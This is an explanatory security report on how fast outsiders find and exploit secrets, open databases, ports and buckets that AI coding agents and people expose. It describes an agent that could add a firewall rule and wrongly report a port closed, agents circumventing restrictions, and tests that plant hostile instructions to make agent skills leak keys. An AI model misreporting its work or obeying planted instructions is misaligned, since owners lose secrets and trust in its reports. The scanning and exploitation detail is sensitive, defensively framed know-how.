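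A search of the text and code found 3,156 skills that appeared to handle secrets in a risky way. The researchers ran each one with Claude Code on an isolated system stocked with fake keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material the skill read. Three reviewers then examined by hand the 1,427 skills that looked suspicious in these runs. They cleared 907, often because the skill was only sending a key to a service that needed it, and confirmed 520, or 3.1% of the sample. Developers had been negligent in 437 of the confirmed skills and malicious in 83.

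The 437 negligent skills had 1,371 problems, and 1,007 of these involved secrets that the program printed or logged. Programmers often add a line that prints a token to check that it has arrived, then forget to remove the line. Only the programmer sees the token when the program runs on their own computer, but when an agent runs it, the printed text goes into the model's context, the text the model works from. One skill for Google's office software printed the tokens that give access to a user's account. A hostile web page that the agent reads later could trick the model into revealing them.

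A secret in the model's context does not yet open an exposure window, because outsiders can't read the session. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 leaked at most once in their three ordinary runs, and the reviewers included them because they leaked under the planted instructions. Exposure is clearer for the 107 skills (0.6% of the sample) whose developers had written secrets directly into the published files. Anyone who downloaded one of these skills had the secret, and some secrets remained in forks after the developers removed them.

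About 72% of the cases with secrets in the published files showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Claude or Copilot in a commit message. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that coding assistants spread insecure habits. The figure would support that conclusion only if the share were lower among skills without such secrets. It may not be, because people who write skills for agents probably use AI tools for much of their work.

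### The missing rate per task

None of these studies measures how often an agent acting alone makes a harmful change per task. Commits don't correspond to tasks, since one task can involve twenty commits or none. UpGuard counted open databases regardless of who had opened them. Chen and colleagues counted each skill once, no matter how many people used it. For PixelLeak, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of firms but not the number of screenshot tasks that ended safely. Anthropic's monitoring rate for circumvented restrictions comes closest, but it counts outputs rather than tasks.

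Surveys miss most short exposures. If an agent opens a database for 30 minutes, a researcher who checks it at one random moment in the year has a 1 in 17,520 chance of finding it open. A database that lacks row-level security all year will be open whenever the researcher looks. The surveys therefore mostly find lasting mistakes and can't measure how often an agent opens something for a quick test and closes it again.

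The studies don't show how a comparable human would do either. GitGuardian's human baseline comes from different people working on different projects. A fair test would give agents and engineers the same tasks, permissions and deadlines, then check every access setting during the work as well as at the end. It would also need tasks where the quickest fix is to open something to everyone, because easy tasks alone could make both groups look safe.

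## How quickly are leaked secrets found and used?

Counts of leaked secrets don't show how soon strangers find them, and owners of leaked keys rarely publish the times. Researchers therefore leak keys of their own and wait. A typical experiment works like this:

1. The researcher creates an AWS key that works but gives access to nothing of value. It may be a canary token or an ordinary key with few permissions.
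2. The researcher publishes the key and notes the time.
3. AWS logs each request that anyone makes with the key, including the time, the sender's internet address and the software that sent it.
4. The result is the time between publication and the first request.

This measures when a key is first used, not when it is found, so someone who copies the key but never tries it doesn't appear in the log. The first request is often just an AWS lookup of the key's owner, which confirms that the key works and changes nothing in the account.

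### Seventy-five keys

In a June 2026 experiment, Codatus made 75 private repositories public, in five groups of 15 that each stayed public for a different length of time. The earliest use of a key came 6 minutes after a repository became public, and most first visits came at about 8 minutes. As far as Codatus could tell, no outsider reached the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

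Fifteen misses don't prove that 60 seconds is safe. If outsiders normally caught 18% of such repositories, they would still miss all 15 about one time in twenty ($0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$). Someone could also have copied a key from one of the 15 repositories without using it.

The 139 recorded uses came from only three operations. One, working from two addresses at a cloud provider, made 126 of them and kept rechecking its collected keys for a day. Another made 8 with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner for secrets. The third made 5 and was the only one to look at what the account contained.

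These operations used keys from 32, 8 and 2 repositories, at most 42 in total, so at least 33 of the 75 keys went unused. These include all 15 keys in the 60-second group and at least 18 from the 60 repositories that were public for longer. Codatus nevertheless writes of the sixth minute, "Past that, the internet is reading it." Some outsiders did read the repositories. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about 9 and a service called leakscanner emailed about 1, but Codatus could not connect either of them to any use of a key.

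When readers asked about the result, the experiment's author, who posts online as peternovakdev, clarified that six minutes was the earliest contact, not the typical one. The author also said that 60 seconds had seemed likely to be long enough to get caught.

### How scanners follow new code

GitHub publishes a feed of recent public activity that programs can read automatically. It includes new commits and private repositories that have just become public. In August 2018 GitHub began delaying each entry by five minutes, according to its *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018). That would fit Codatus's earliest case, with five minutes for the delay and one for a scanner to fetch the repository and try the key. But GitHub now warns in its documentation that the delay can be anywhere from 30 seconds to 6 hours, depending on the time of day.

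A delayed feed could also explain why nobody found the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds. Suppose a repository becomes public at 10:00 and private again at 10:01. If the feed lists the change at 10:05, a scanner can no longer fetch the repository.

If a key is deleted from a repository that stays public, scanners can still find it later in the repository's history. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes a 2023 test in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deleted their AWS keys immediately after uploading them, so that the leak would look like a real mistake. An intruder still found the keys and began using them within five minutes.

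Search is another way to find new code. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) uploaded a known string to GitHub once a minute for 24 hours and timed how long it took to appear in GitHub's search results. The median was 20 seconds, with a range from half a second to over four minutes. The sample of about 1,440 uploads is far larger than in any of the experiments with keys, but it shows only how soon a scanner could find a secret. They also found that a single user who searched every half hour, within GitHub's limits, would see about 99% of the new files that matched their searches.

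In the same study, Meli and colleagues found 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, over nearly six months from October 2017 and in a separate snapshot of older projects. Thousands of new secrets appeared every day. Developers were much slower than the search engine. About 94% of secrets were still in the current files an hour after the researchers found them, and 81% were still there after 16 days. None of the developers who removed a secret but kept the repository had also removed it from the history.

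### Earlier experiments with planted keys

In 2020 the consumer technology site Comparitech published AWS keys on GitHub and saw the first abuse one minute later (*AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*). Requests using the keys came from 547 internet addresses, mostly in the first hour. Comparitech thinks the attackers were routing requests through other people's computers, so there were probably far fewer than 547 attackers.

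Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) is unusual in giving separate times for discovery and use. According to TechTarget, the company left keys in nine kinds of honeypot, which it ran for six months. On GitHub, outsiders found and used the key within two minutes. They found a public bucket after an hour and used the key inside it eight hours after exposure. A web server had its first visitor after three minutes, but nobody used its key.

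Idan Ben Ari of the security consultancy Cybenari compared more places, usually with one canary token in each. They included npm and PyPI, which distribute ready-made code for programmers; Docker Hub, which distributes programs packaged with everything they need to run; and Pastebin, a site for sharing text. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?* gives his account in translation, and ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* lists the times he measured. Clutch Security, which sells protection for this kind of key, made a similar comparison, reported in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024).

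Two later experiments also looked beyond GitHub. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes how the security vendor Entro leaked working keys on GitHub, Pastebin and the discussion site Reddit. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, put canary tokens on GitHub and two rival code-hosting services, GitLab and Bitbucket, for *Leaked and Still Live*.

| Experiment | Place | Sample | Time to first use |
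|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech, 2020 | GitHub | At least 2 keys | 1 minute |
| Unit 42, 2023 | GitHub | Not given | Within 5 minutes |
| Orca Security, 2023 | GitHub | Not given | 2 minutes |
| Orca Security, 2023 | Public bucket | Not given | 8 hours |
| Pack, 2024 | GitHub | 1 key | Minutes |
| Pack, 2024 | Shop website | 1 key | 3 days |
| Cybenari, 2024, from ThreatDown | npm | 1 key | Under 60 seconds |
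| Cybenari | PyPI | 1 key | 119 seconds |
| Cybenari | GitHub | 1 key | 127 seconds |
| Cybenari | Pastebin | 1 key | 50 minutes |
| Cybenari | Website | 1 key | 47 hours |
| Cybenari | Docker Hub | 1 key | 6.9 days |
| Cybenari | GitLab, Bitbucket | 1 key each | Never |
| Clutch, 2024, from Help Net Security | GitHub, Docker Hub | Not given | Minutes |
| Clutch | PyPI, Pastebin | Not given | Hours |
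| Clutch | GitLab | Not given | 1 to 5 days |
| Clutch | npm | Not given | Never |
| Entro, 2025, from Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Not given | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | GitHub | 1 key | Within an hour (43 uses) |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | GitLab | 1 key | Within an hour (2 uses) |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | Bitbucket | 1 key | Not in 48 hours |
| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub, private repositories made public | 75 keys | 6 minutes at the earliest, mostly about 8 |

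### Why the results conflict

The experiments agree that someone is likely to try an AWS key on GitHub within minutes. They agree much less about other places.

On Docker Hub, Clutch's keys lasted minutes and Ben Ari's lasted almost a week, even though he had given his program a name meant to attract attackers. Chance could explain the difference, since a scanner has to download and unpack a whole program to find a key inside it, and some operators may check only a selection of programs. The published accounts don't contain enough detail to confirm this. The longer time may be just as typical, but an owner who has leaked a key there should plan for the shorter one.

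For npm, the results conflict in the opposite direction. Ben Ari's token was used in under a minute, while Clutch's key was never used. A likely reason is that some legitimate services, as Ben Ari thinks, download and run every new package, perhaps to check it. His packages contained working programs with the token written into them, so running one could set off the alert. If Clutch's package only contained a key and did nothing with it, the same services could have run it without setting off an alert. Ben Ari doesn't think this explains all the uses, because one address repeatedly used the tokens from both npm and PyPI, which he takes to be the work of an attacker.

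Tests on GitLab have produced a different result almost every time. Clutch's key lasted between one and five days, Truffle Security's had two uses in the first hour and Ben Ari's had none. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) reports that a key a researcher leaked there in April 2024 also went unused for a week. These results may be compatible, because if strangers try half of the keys leaked on GitLab within a week, a researcher who leaks one key has an even chance of seeing no use in that time.

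There are still good reasons to expect scanners to find leaked keys fastest on GitHub. It is more popular than its rivals, which Truffle Security says are harder to monitor automatically. GitLab can list projects by their latest activity, but a scanner has to do more work to find what changed. Bitbucket can list new repositories but not recently changed ones. A leaked key may therefore go undiscovered for longer on either service, at least until someone builds a scanner that does the extra work.

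How the key became public may matter too. The one- and two-minute cases came from keys researchers uploaded to public repositories, whereas Codatus made private repositories public and saw no use before the sixth minute. A scanner relying on a feed with a five-minute delay couldn't have found a key within two minutes, so either the scanner in those cases found the key another way, perhaps through search, or the feed was running faster at the time. A newly public repository might take longer to appear in search than a new commit, but none of these experiments leaked matching keys both ways, so the difference could have another cause.

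The experiments in the table also planted no keys on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that when Truffle Security collected leaked AWS keys from across the internet in 2026, Hugging Face was the largest single source, with 8,482 different keys.

### Fastest times and typical times

Headlines about leaked keys usually give the fastest case. ThreatDown's "one minute" is the time for Ben Ari's single npm token, and in that case an automatic service may have run the package. His GitHub time is also unclear. He says at one point that the first attempt came within a few seconds and at another that it took a couple of minutes, while ThreatDown gives 127 seconds.

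The attack times in Clutch's results also got shorter in the retelling. Help Net Security reports that attackers took a few minutes on GitHub and Docker Hub, while Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* gives "within seconds" for high-traffic platforms. The latter also reports that when Clutch replaced its keys every hour and leaked the new ones, attackers compromised them at the same rate, and it presents this as a failure of rotation. But leaking each replacement exposes a new key, so the test can't show whether revoking the old one protected anything.

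The fastest case helps someone who has just leaked a key decide whether they can ignore an exposure of a few minutes, but it doesn't show how likely it is that anyone used the key. Estimating that would require the share of keys that strangers had tried after five minutes, an hour, a day and so on. Codatus's experiment comes closest to measuring this, and even there at least 30% of the keys in the longer groups went unused. Entro gives an average time, but not the number of keys or separate times for its three sites, so one quick case on GitHub could have lowered the average considerably.

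Old leaks also suggest that not every leaked key is immediately abused in a destructive way. Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs from public sources in August 2026 and found that 9,308 still worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026). If every leak led to a huge bill within minutes, more owners would presumably have noticed and revoked their keys. This evidence is weak because an intruder may use a key quietly, and owners who suffered obvious abuse may have revoked their keys before the researchers could include them.

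### Who is trying the keys?

Not everyone who tries a leaked key is an attacker, though reports on these experiments tend to say so. Pack put his keys in a GitHub repository named "Canaries" and explained there that they were for research. In an interview for CyberWire's *Leaking your AWS API keys, on purpose?* (2024), he said that the first attempt came from AWS, because GitHub sends it anything that looks like an AWS key for checking. Almost all the rest came from GitGuardian, and only a couple came from addresses with a record of scanning the internet. The last alert arrived about an hour after he deleted the repository.

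Individual researchers also test leaked keys. In the CISA case, Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that he tested the contractor's AWS keys to see whether they worked and which systems they opened. In a log, his requests could look the same as a thief's first requests.

IP addresses do little to separate attackers from harmless visitors. Ben Ari checked the 45 addresses that had used his tokens against 92 security databases. Of the 4,140 verdicts, only 7 were "malicious" and 2 "suspicious". He concluded that the databases were useless for spotting this kind of attack. They may well be, but his figures would look similar if many of the visitors were harmless.

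Some of the people who find leaked secrets quickly are certainly criminals. The intruder in Unit 42's experiment rented computers to mine cryptocurrency after the researchers lifted AWS's quarantine. When the security company Permiso leaked a key on GitHub in 2024, a commercial sex-chat service was using it within minutes, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

Experiments can also miss criminals. Unit 42 found that its intruder kept a list of AWS accounts that had leaked keys before and ignored any new keys from them, probably to avoid researchers, so the team had to create a new account for each leak. Truffle Security notes that some scanners can recognise canary tokens and avoid them. A log full of security companies may therefore partly reflect which visitors tried the planted keys, and a real company's key could attract criminals who never touched Pack's.

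### Secrets other than AWS keys

Nearly all these experiments used AWS keys, which are unusually easy to find and test because the identifying part has a fixed format and a single request shows whether the key works. A thief can also turn a working key into computing time straight away. The keys are convenient for researchers too, because AWS logs how each key is used and a free service supplies them as canary tokens.

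AWS keys are a small share of leaked secrets. AWS key identifiers made up 2.3% of the different secrets in the data from Meli and colleagues (4,648 of 201,642), compared with 42% for Google API keys. The secrets Truffle Security found on GitLab and Bitbucket were most often for Google's cloud and for MongoDB, a database system.

Passwords are harder to recognise because they can be almost any string, so Meli and colleagues left them out of their search. Even a small change in form can hide a key from some scanners. Unit 42 first published its AWS keys in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain text, and no intruder found them. Publicly available scanners such as TruffleHog can find keys in that form, so other intruders might have found them.

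Strangers can also quickly find and use a secret that has no standard format. Years before his experiment, Pack had accidentally published a script containing the address and password of an email account, and strangers tried to log in within minutes. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes decoy buckets that contained login instructions for a server. In eight cases, someone read the instructions, followed them exactly and tried to log in, which a program that searches for only one kind of key could not do.

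## How quickly are open ports, databases and buckets found?

Every machine on the public internet has a numerical address, and a scanner can try them all for open ports. Someone running a scanner can therefore find the database that the invented shop's agent has just opened without having heard of the shop.

### Trying every address

IPv4, the older addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. About 3.7 billion are public, and the rest are reserved for private networks and other special purposes. Searching them all was once slow. Nmap, a general-purpose scanner, would have needed about two months to check one port on every address, even at the fastest settings University of Michigan researchers tried.

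The same researchers, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, introduced a free scanner that does the job in under an hour. It works like this:

1. ZMap sends one small packet, called a probe, asking an address to open a connection on a chosen port.
2. It goes straight on to another address, in random order, without waiting for a reply.
3. If the port is open, the machine usually replies within a second, and ZMap records the address.

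An ordinary server with a gigabit connection can send 1.4 million probes a second, so the time for one port is

$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{9}\ \text{addresses}}{1.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{probes per second}} \approx 2{,}640\ \text{seconds} = 44\ \text{minutes}.$$

That matches the time the researchers measured. They estimate that one probe per address finds about 98% of listening machines. A year later, in *Zippier ZMap*, Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) reached almost 15 million probes a second on a ten-gigabit connection, which cut the time to 4.5 minutes.

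The shop's database was open for 30 minutes. A single machine with a gigabit connection, repeatedly scanning the internet for that port, would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching the shop in that time. A ten-gigabit machine would reach it at least five times. Scanners can work this fast, but these figures don't measure how often anyone scans a particular port at that rate.

A scan of this kind covers only one of 65,536 port numbers. Checking them all would take one gigabit machine about five and a half years, so scanners concentrate on the likely ones, such as 5432, the usual port for the database PostgreSQL. Moving a service to an unusual port can therefore delay discovery, but people who scan know that services are often moved this way. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 3% of HTTP services run on port 80, the standard one. ZMap's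 developers have since changed it so that one scan can cover several ports.

Keeping an address private doesn't help much either. The anonymity network Tor has entry points called bridges, whose addresses it doesn't publish, so that censors can't block them. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the whole internet on two common ports and found 79% to 86% of the bridges then in use.

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has far too many addresses for this method. Trying all $2^{128}$ of them at 1.4 million a second would take about $8 \times 10^{24}$ years. Even a single standard subnet, the block a provider might give to one household, would take over 400,000 years. People who scan IPv6 therefore need a list of likely addresses to start from. But many servers also have an IPv4 address, and a scanner can find them through that.

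Much of this scanning is legitimate. In the first three months of 2024, ZMap sent 35% of the packets in internet-wide scans for open TCP ports, the kind that websites and databases use, according to Durumeric and colleagues. Most of its traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. The largest source was Google's cloud, where Palo Alto Networks runs a service that tells companies which of their systems are exposed. But criminals use ZMap too, and variants of Mirai and Medusa, two networks of hijacked devices, include it. The shop could not tell from a probe in its log which kind of sender was responsible.

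### From contact to theft

Reports about exposed servers often use the word "attack" for four different events.

| Event | What happens | What the owner has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | An outsider's program sends a probe or request, and the system replies | Nothing yet, but an outsider knows the system is there |
| Login attempt | The outsider tries a password | Nothing, if the password is wrong |
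| Entry | The outsider gets in | Control over who uses the system |
| Theft | The outsider copies data | The secrecy of that data |

An exposed service is discovered when an outsider contacts it, and abuse begins when an outsider gets in. A reply to a probe doesn't prove that a service is there, because network equipment sometimes answers for machines that run nothing on that port. Durumeric and colleagues therefore describe ZMap as finding only potential services, which another program has to check.

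The login determines how far apart these events are. If a database has an open port and a strong password, thousands of outsiders may contact it without any getting in. If the login check is off, as it was in the shop, an outsider can get in at the first contact. Both databases look the same to a port scanner, although only the one without a login check is an open database.

Many visitors to a server never try to get in. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) studied honeypots at five cloud providers and on two educational networks, mostly with data from July 2021. On the usual port for SSH, the standard service for controlling a server remotely, 24% of traffic contained no attempt to log in or bypass the login. On the usual web port, 75% of requests contained no attack that the researchers could detect. Some of these visitors may have been gathering targets for later,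 so they weren't necessarily harmless.

### Decoy servers in 2026

AI servers are among the newest systems that people leave open by mistake. A company that runs its own AI model may use software such as Ollama or vLLM to make it available to other programs over a network. If the server has no login, anyone who can reach it can use the model at the company's expense. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 such servers that Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, put online as decoys in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses, or about one request per decoy every 80 seconds.

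Only about 6% of those addresses, or more than 600, asked a model to generate anything during the four weeks, even though the decoys appeared to offer this free to anyone. About three quarters of the requests just checked what was there, for example by asking for a list of models or the software's version. Another 1,362 addresses looked for files that might contain passwords or cloud keys, which an owner might not expect from visitors to an AI server.

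Lenhard concludes that scanners will find an open AI server "within minutes", but the only arrival time he reports is five hours, for the first malicious request. Both could be right, since a harmless scanner may have come earlier. Five hours is also the earliest time among 14 decoys, so the first malicious request probably took longer to reach a typical decoy. An open database might attract different visitors and be found more quickly or more slowly.

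In October 2026 the security company Sekoia described an intrusion into its decoy running Flowise, a platform that connects AI models to a company's databases, passwords and other tools. The intruder stole the decoy's credentials, then tried to turn its AI agent into an assistant for planning attacks. Platforms like this are tempting targets because breaking into one can give access to every connected system. But this single case doesn't show how often contact leads to theft.

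The largest recent count comes from Uphill Security's *Harvesting SSH Credentials* (2026), which ran 15 decoy SSH servers around the world during July. The servers received 1,531,053 login attempts from 6,790 addresses, an average of one per server every 26 seconds. The count excludes scans and other kinds of attack, so the total traffic was higher.

The attempts were less evenly spread than the average suggests. One hosting network, with 110 of the addresses, accounted for 29% of the attempts, and almost half came from four networks with a combined 171 addresses. A few persistent programs can therefore produce an alarming total. Blocking one network could reduce that total by more than a quarter, but a weak password would be no safer.

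A server can also receive many login attempts without anyone getting in. Each decoy received about 102,000 guesses during the month. If a server's password were 12 random letters and digits, the chance that any of those guesses was right would be less than one in 30 quadrillion. The guesses came from lists, with fewer than 98,000 different passwords tried across all 15 decoys, and a password on those lists might be guessed within minutes.

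Results also vary between decoys for no obvious reason. Izhikevich and colleagues compared four identical decoys that GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, ran with the same provider in Singapore. One had about a thousand times as many visiting addresses from a particular Mexican network as the others. A researcher who ran only that decoy would have reached very different conclusions about how many visitors a new server gets than one who ran only one of the others.

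### Search engines for exposed systems

An outsider can find an open port without scanning for it. The search engines Censys and Shodan scan the internet continuously and let users search the results, for example for every server running a certain database. Security teams use them to check their own systems, and attackers can use them to choose targets.

To measure the effect, Izhikevich and colleagues set up decoys on addresses at Stanford University. Eighteen addresses had hosted nothing for at least four years, and the team let either Censys or Shodan find one service on each. Another seven had previously hosted a web page that both search engines listed, but the team blocked them from finding the new decoys. Eight control addresses had no recent history and were hidden from both search engines. The table gives the malicious traffic per hour as a multiple of what the controls received.

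| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Address listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet, an older remote login service | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Listing increased attacks on all three services, and attackers tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on listed servers. But each figure for a current listing comes from only three addresses, too few to give an exact multiple.

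In the paper's text, the 7.3 refers to websites that are listed on Censys or Shodan, but in its table it refers to addresses listed in the past. Those seven addresses had also been sending out internet-wide research scans for at least two years, which could have attracted attackers independently of the search engines.

Cloud providers reuse addresses, so if the effect of past listings is real, a newly rented server may receive extra attacks because of what an earlier customer ran at its address. The shop's address could also keep attracting strangers after the port was closed if a search engine had recorded the database between 14:00 and 14:30.

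### A firewall that appears closed

The owner can't always tell from the firewall whether a port is open. A software flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-16503, left a database open to the internet on servers whose firewall could list the port as blocked.

The flaw is in a template from VPS.org, a server rental company, that lets customers install Supabase and its PostgreSQL database with one click. CERT/CC's *VPS.org one-click deployment templates contain multiple vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that the template makes the database available on every network connection the server has. It also gives every customer's database the same password, "postgres", for an account with full control.

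A cautious customer might try to close the port with UFW, a common firewall program on Linux servers. It may not work, for the following reason:

1. The template runs the database in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. The software that runs the container is called Docker.
2. Docker adds its own network rules to the server, so that traffic for port 5432 reaches the database inside the container.
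3. The customer tells UFW to block port 5432, and UFW adds a rule to do so.
4. A stranger's connection follows Docker's rule to the database and never reaches the UFW rule.
5. The customer checks UFW, which still lists the port as blocked.

NVD's *CVE-2026-16503 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, says the exposure "bypasses" a standard UFW setup. CERT/CC says more cautiously that it "can bypass" one. A separate firewall in front of the server, such as a cloud provider's, could still block the connection.

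An agent asked to close the port could easily add the UFW rule, see it in the rule list and report that the port is blocked, while the database is still open. Trying to connect from a machine outside the network would reveal the mistake.

Anyone who reaches a database set up with this template could get in with one guess, because "postgres" is an obvious password to try. CERT/CC warns that an intruder could read, change or delete everything in the database and leave a way back in, but it does not report a known break-in. It published the notice on 31 July 2026, eight weeks after first trying to notify VPS.org. At that point it had not been able to reach the company, and there was no fix.

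### Buckets have to be found by name

Scanners can't find a public bucket by probing addresses, because it has no address of its own. An outsider needs the bucket's name to open it, and cloud providers don't publish a list of names. A bucket's name on AWS can be up to about 60 characters long, which allows roughly $10^{101}$ names, far too many to try. Outsiders have to guess likely names or find them somewhere else, such as in a web page or in records of the addresses that people's computers look up.

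*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* tested which bucket names scanners guess. In February 2022 the researchers put 112 public buckets on AWS and left them up for six months. They named 48 by joining the name of a company, university or government agency to a word such as "production" or "private". Others had names taken from the word lists of popular bucket scanners, names that suggested cryptocurrency or passports, or names made of 16 random characters. Each bucket held the same nine files, including a fake list of clients with social security numbers.

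Buckets named after companies drew by far the most visitors. Each had visits from 195 different addresses on average, compared with about one for the control buckets, whose names the team had kept out of word lists and leaks. The most visited was "teslaproduction", with 467 addresses. The word added to the name also mattered, as "fbisecurity" had visits from 127 addresses and "fbihidden" from only 4. Visitors were probably guessing words that companies use in bucket names, and few people name a bucket "hidden".

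Leaking a bucket's random name made surprisingly little difference. The researchers posted some of the random names on GitHub, Pastebin, Twitter and elsewhere, and on average only about six IP addresses visited each of those buckets in six months. Unlike an AWS key, a string of 16 random characters has no format that a scanner can recognise.

The earliest visit came quickly, but more serious actions took much longer.

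| Time after the buckets went online | Earliest event in any of the 112 buckets |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Someone listed the files in "walmartdownload" |
| 10 days | Someone uploaded a file explaining how to make a bucket private |
| 27 days | Someone downloaded a fake email backup from "tesladownload" |
| 134 days | Someone tried to delete one of the researchers' files |

The 40-minute figure is therefore the time to contact, while the first download took 78 days on average. This suggests that an owner who makes a public bucket private within a day often loses nothing. But that isn't guaranteed, since the key in Orca Security's decoy bucket was used after only eight hours. The honeybuckets also date from 2022, before people could use AI agents to search through what they found.

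Agents may be more likely than people to choose a name that outsiders can guess, although the study did not test this. An agent that creates a bucket for a shop's product pictures will probably choose a descriptive name, such as the shop's name followed by "production". In the study, "production" was the most visited word overall.

### The visitors who read the document

A download doesn't show what the visitor intends to do with the file, so in October 2022 the same researchers set up another 120 buckets to find out. They named them after 60 large American companies, half of which had a public procedure for reporting security flaws. Buckets named after companies with a procedure had visits from about 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for the rest. Some companies pay for such reports, so the hope of a reward may have drawn more visitors. But companies that already attract more attacks may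 also be more likely to set up a procedure.

Each bucket contained a text document that appeared to come from a contractor. It gave the contractor's email address and a username and password for an SSH server that supposedly held the key to some encrypted financial files. The reader also had to add a three-digit number to the password. The server was a honeypot that let nobody in. The researchers changed the password in the document every hour so they could tell which download the password in a login attempt had come from.

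The researchers recorded 182 addresses that downloaded the document, and traced over 3,000 login attempts to eight visitors who had used its password. Three of the eight tried all thousand possible endings of the password, which accounts for nearly all the attempts. The other five tried eight passwords at most. In the earliest case, 16 days after the buckets went online, one visitor found a bucket, downloaded the document and tried the login within three minutes. Both of the visitor's addresses belonged to a company that tests other companies' security.

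The researchers count all eight as malicious because the document made clear that the server belonged to someone else and they had no permission to log in. That is a reasonable standard, although at least one of the eight left out the three digits and so could not have got in. The other downloaders may have been harmless or may have read the document and suspected a trap. About 4% of the addresses that downloaded the document led to a login attempt, and no attempt succeeded.

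Hardly anyone warned the researchers that their buckets were public. AWS notified them about only four of the 232 buckets in the two experiments, and outsiders had prompted at least some of those notices. One visitor wrote to the email address in the document to report that a bucket was public, asked to be paid for the discovery, and sent three more messages insisting on payment.

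## What do intruders do in the window, and how large can the harm be?

Most people who find an exposed system look at it and leave. The few who go further usually want something they can sell or use straight away.

### What intruders do with access

An intruder with a cloud key can rent computers at the owner's expense. When Unit 42 lifted AWS's quarantine on its decoy key in 2023, the intruder's program made more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started large machines in several parts of the world to mine cryptocurrency. Between 30 August and 6 October, the researchers counted 474 machines mining for the same operation, probably on victims' accounts. At AWS's list price of about $3.70 an hour for that type of machine, running all 474 for a day would cost about $42,000, although they may never all have run at once.

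Intruders also use stolen keys to run AI models. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes React2Keys, a campaign in which the intruder stole login tokens for Claude Code and used the model on the victims' subscriptions. In a case described in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, another intruder used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud. Machines already running keep adding to the bill after the owner revokes the key, until somebody switches them off.

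Intruders can steal data very quickly. In May 2026 an intruder's AI agent copied an entire internal database in under two minutes, according to Sysdig, a cloud security company. The invented shop's database was open for 15 times as long. The React2Keys intruder also took data from victims' databases and copied code repositories with their full history, which can include passwords that developers deleted years ago. The intruder still has these copies after the owner corrects the settings.

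Some intruders set up access they can use later. The intruder behind React2Keys added a login key to victims' servers, and that key still works after the owner has fixed the original flaw. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in November 2025 an intruder who found AWS keys in a public bucket took over 19 identities (the users and roles that can act in an AWS account). Closing the bucket would not have ended the intruder's access to any of them.

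A single system can also lead to many others. In React2Keys, the intruder used one stolen credential to open a secrets manager, where a company keeps its keys and passwords, and took everything in it. Even after closing the server that leaked the credential, the company would have to replace everything in the secrets manager. The connected systems may also belong to other people. The React2Keys intruder used one victim's AWS account to search for more victims, who would have seen the requests coming from the account's owner.

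Extortion can follow any of these. The intruder threatens to publish stolen data, or deletes or locks the owner's copy, and demands money. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers a Google report on several extortion operations that stole AI models, source code and research. It also describes a group that sells stolen data or passes it to extortionists, so a demand may come from someone who was never in the system. The threat of publication lasts as long as anyone has a copy, and a victim who pays can't check that the copies are gone.

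Powis's *From Canary Intelligence to C2* describes a group that collected stolen cloud credentials and secured its servers carefully, but left two of its own databases exposed. Other intruders had already hit both databases with a cryptocurrency miner and a ransom attack.

### How fast do intruders move once inside?

The shortest time reported in 2026 for an intruder to get from one server to another is eight seconds. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) relates Sysdig's account of an intruder on a server running Marimo, a program for data analysis. Eight seconds after opening a new connection to that server, the intruder had used a stolen AWS key to fetch a login key and had logged in to a bastion, a gateway server that leads to internal machines.

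The intruder first connected to the Marimo server at 12:52, about six hours before running the finished attack program, which took eight seconds. The session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands, as the intruder wrote and corrected the program by hand. An owner watching the server would have had about six hours to notice the intruder before the program ran, but far less time if the intruder had arrived with a finished program.

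The intruder did not use AI. Sysdig adds that the intruder avoided a trap that had caught every AI-run attacker it had studied that exploited the same flaw. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that an intruder is using AI.

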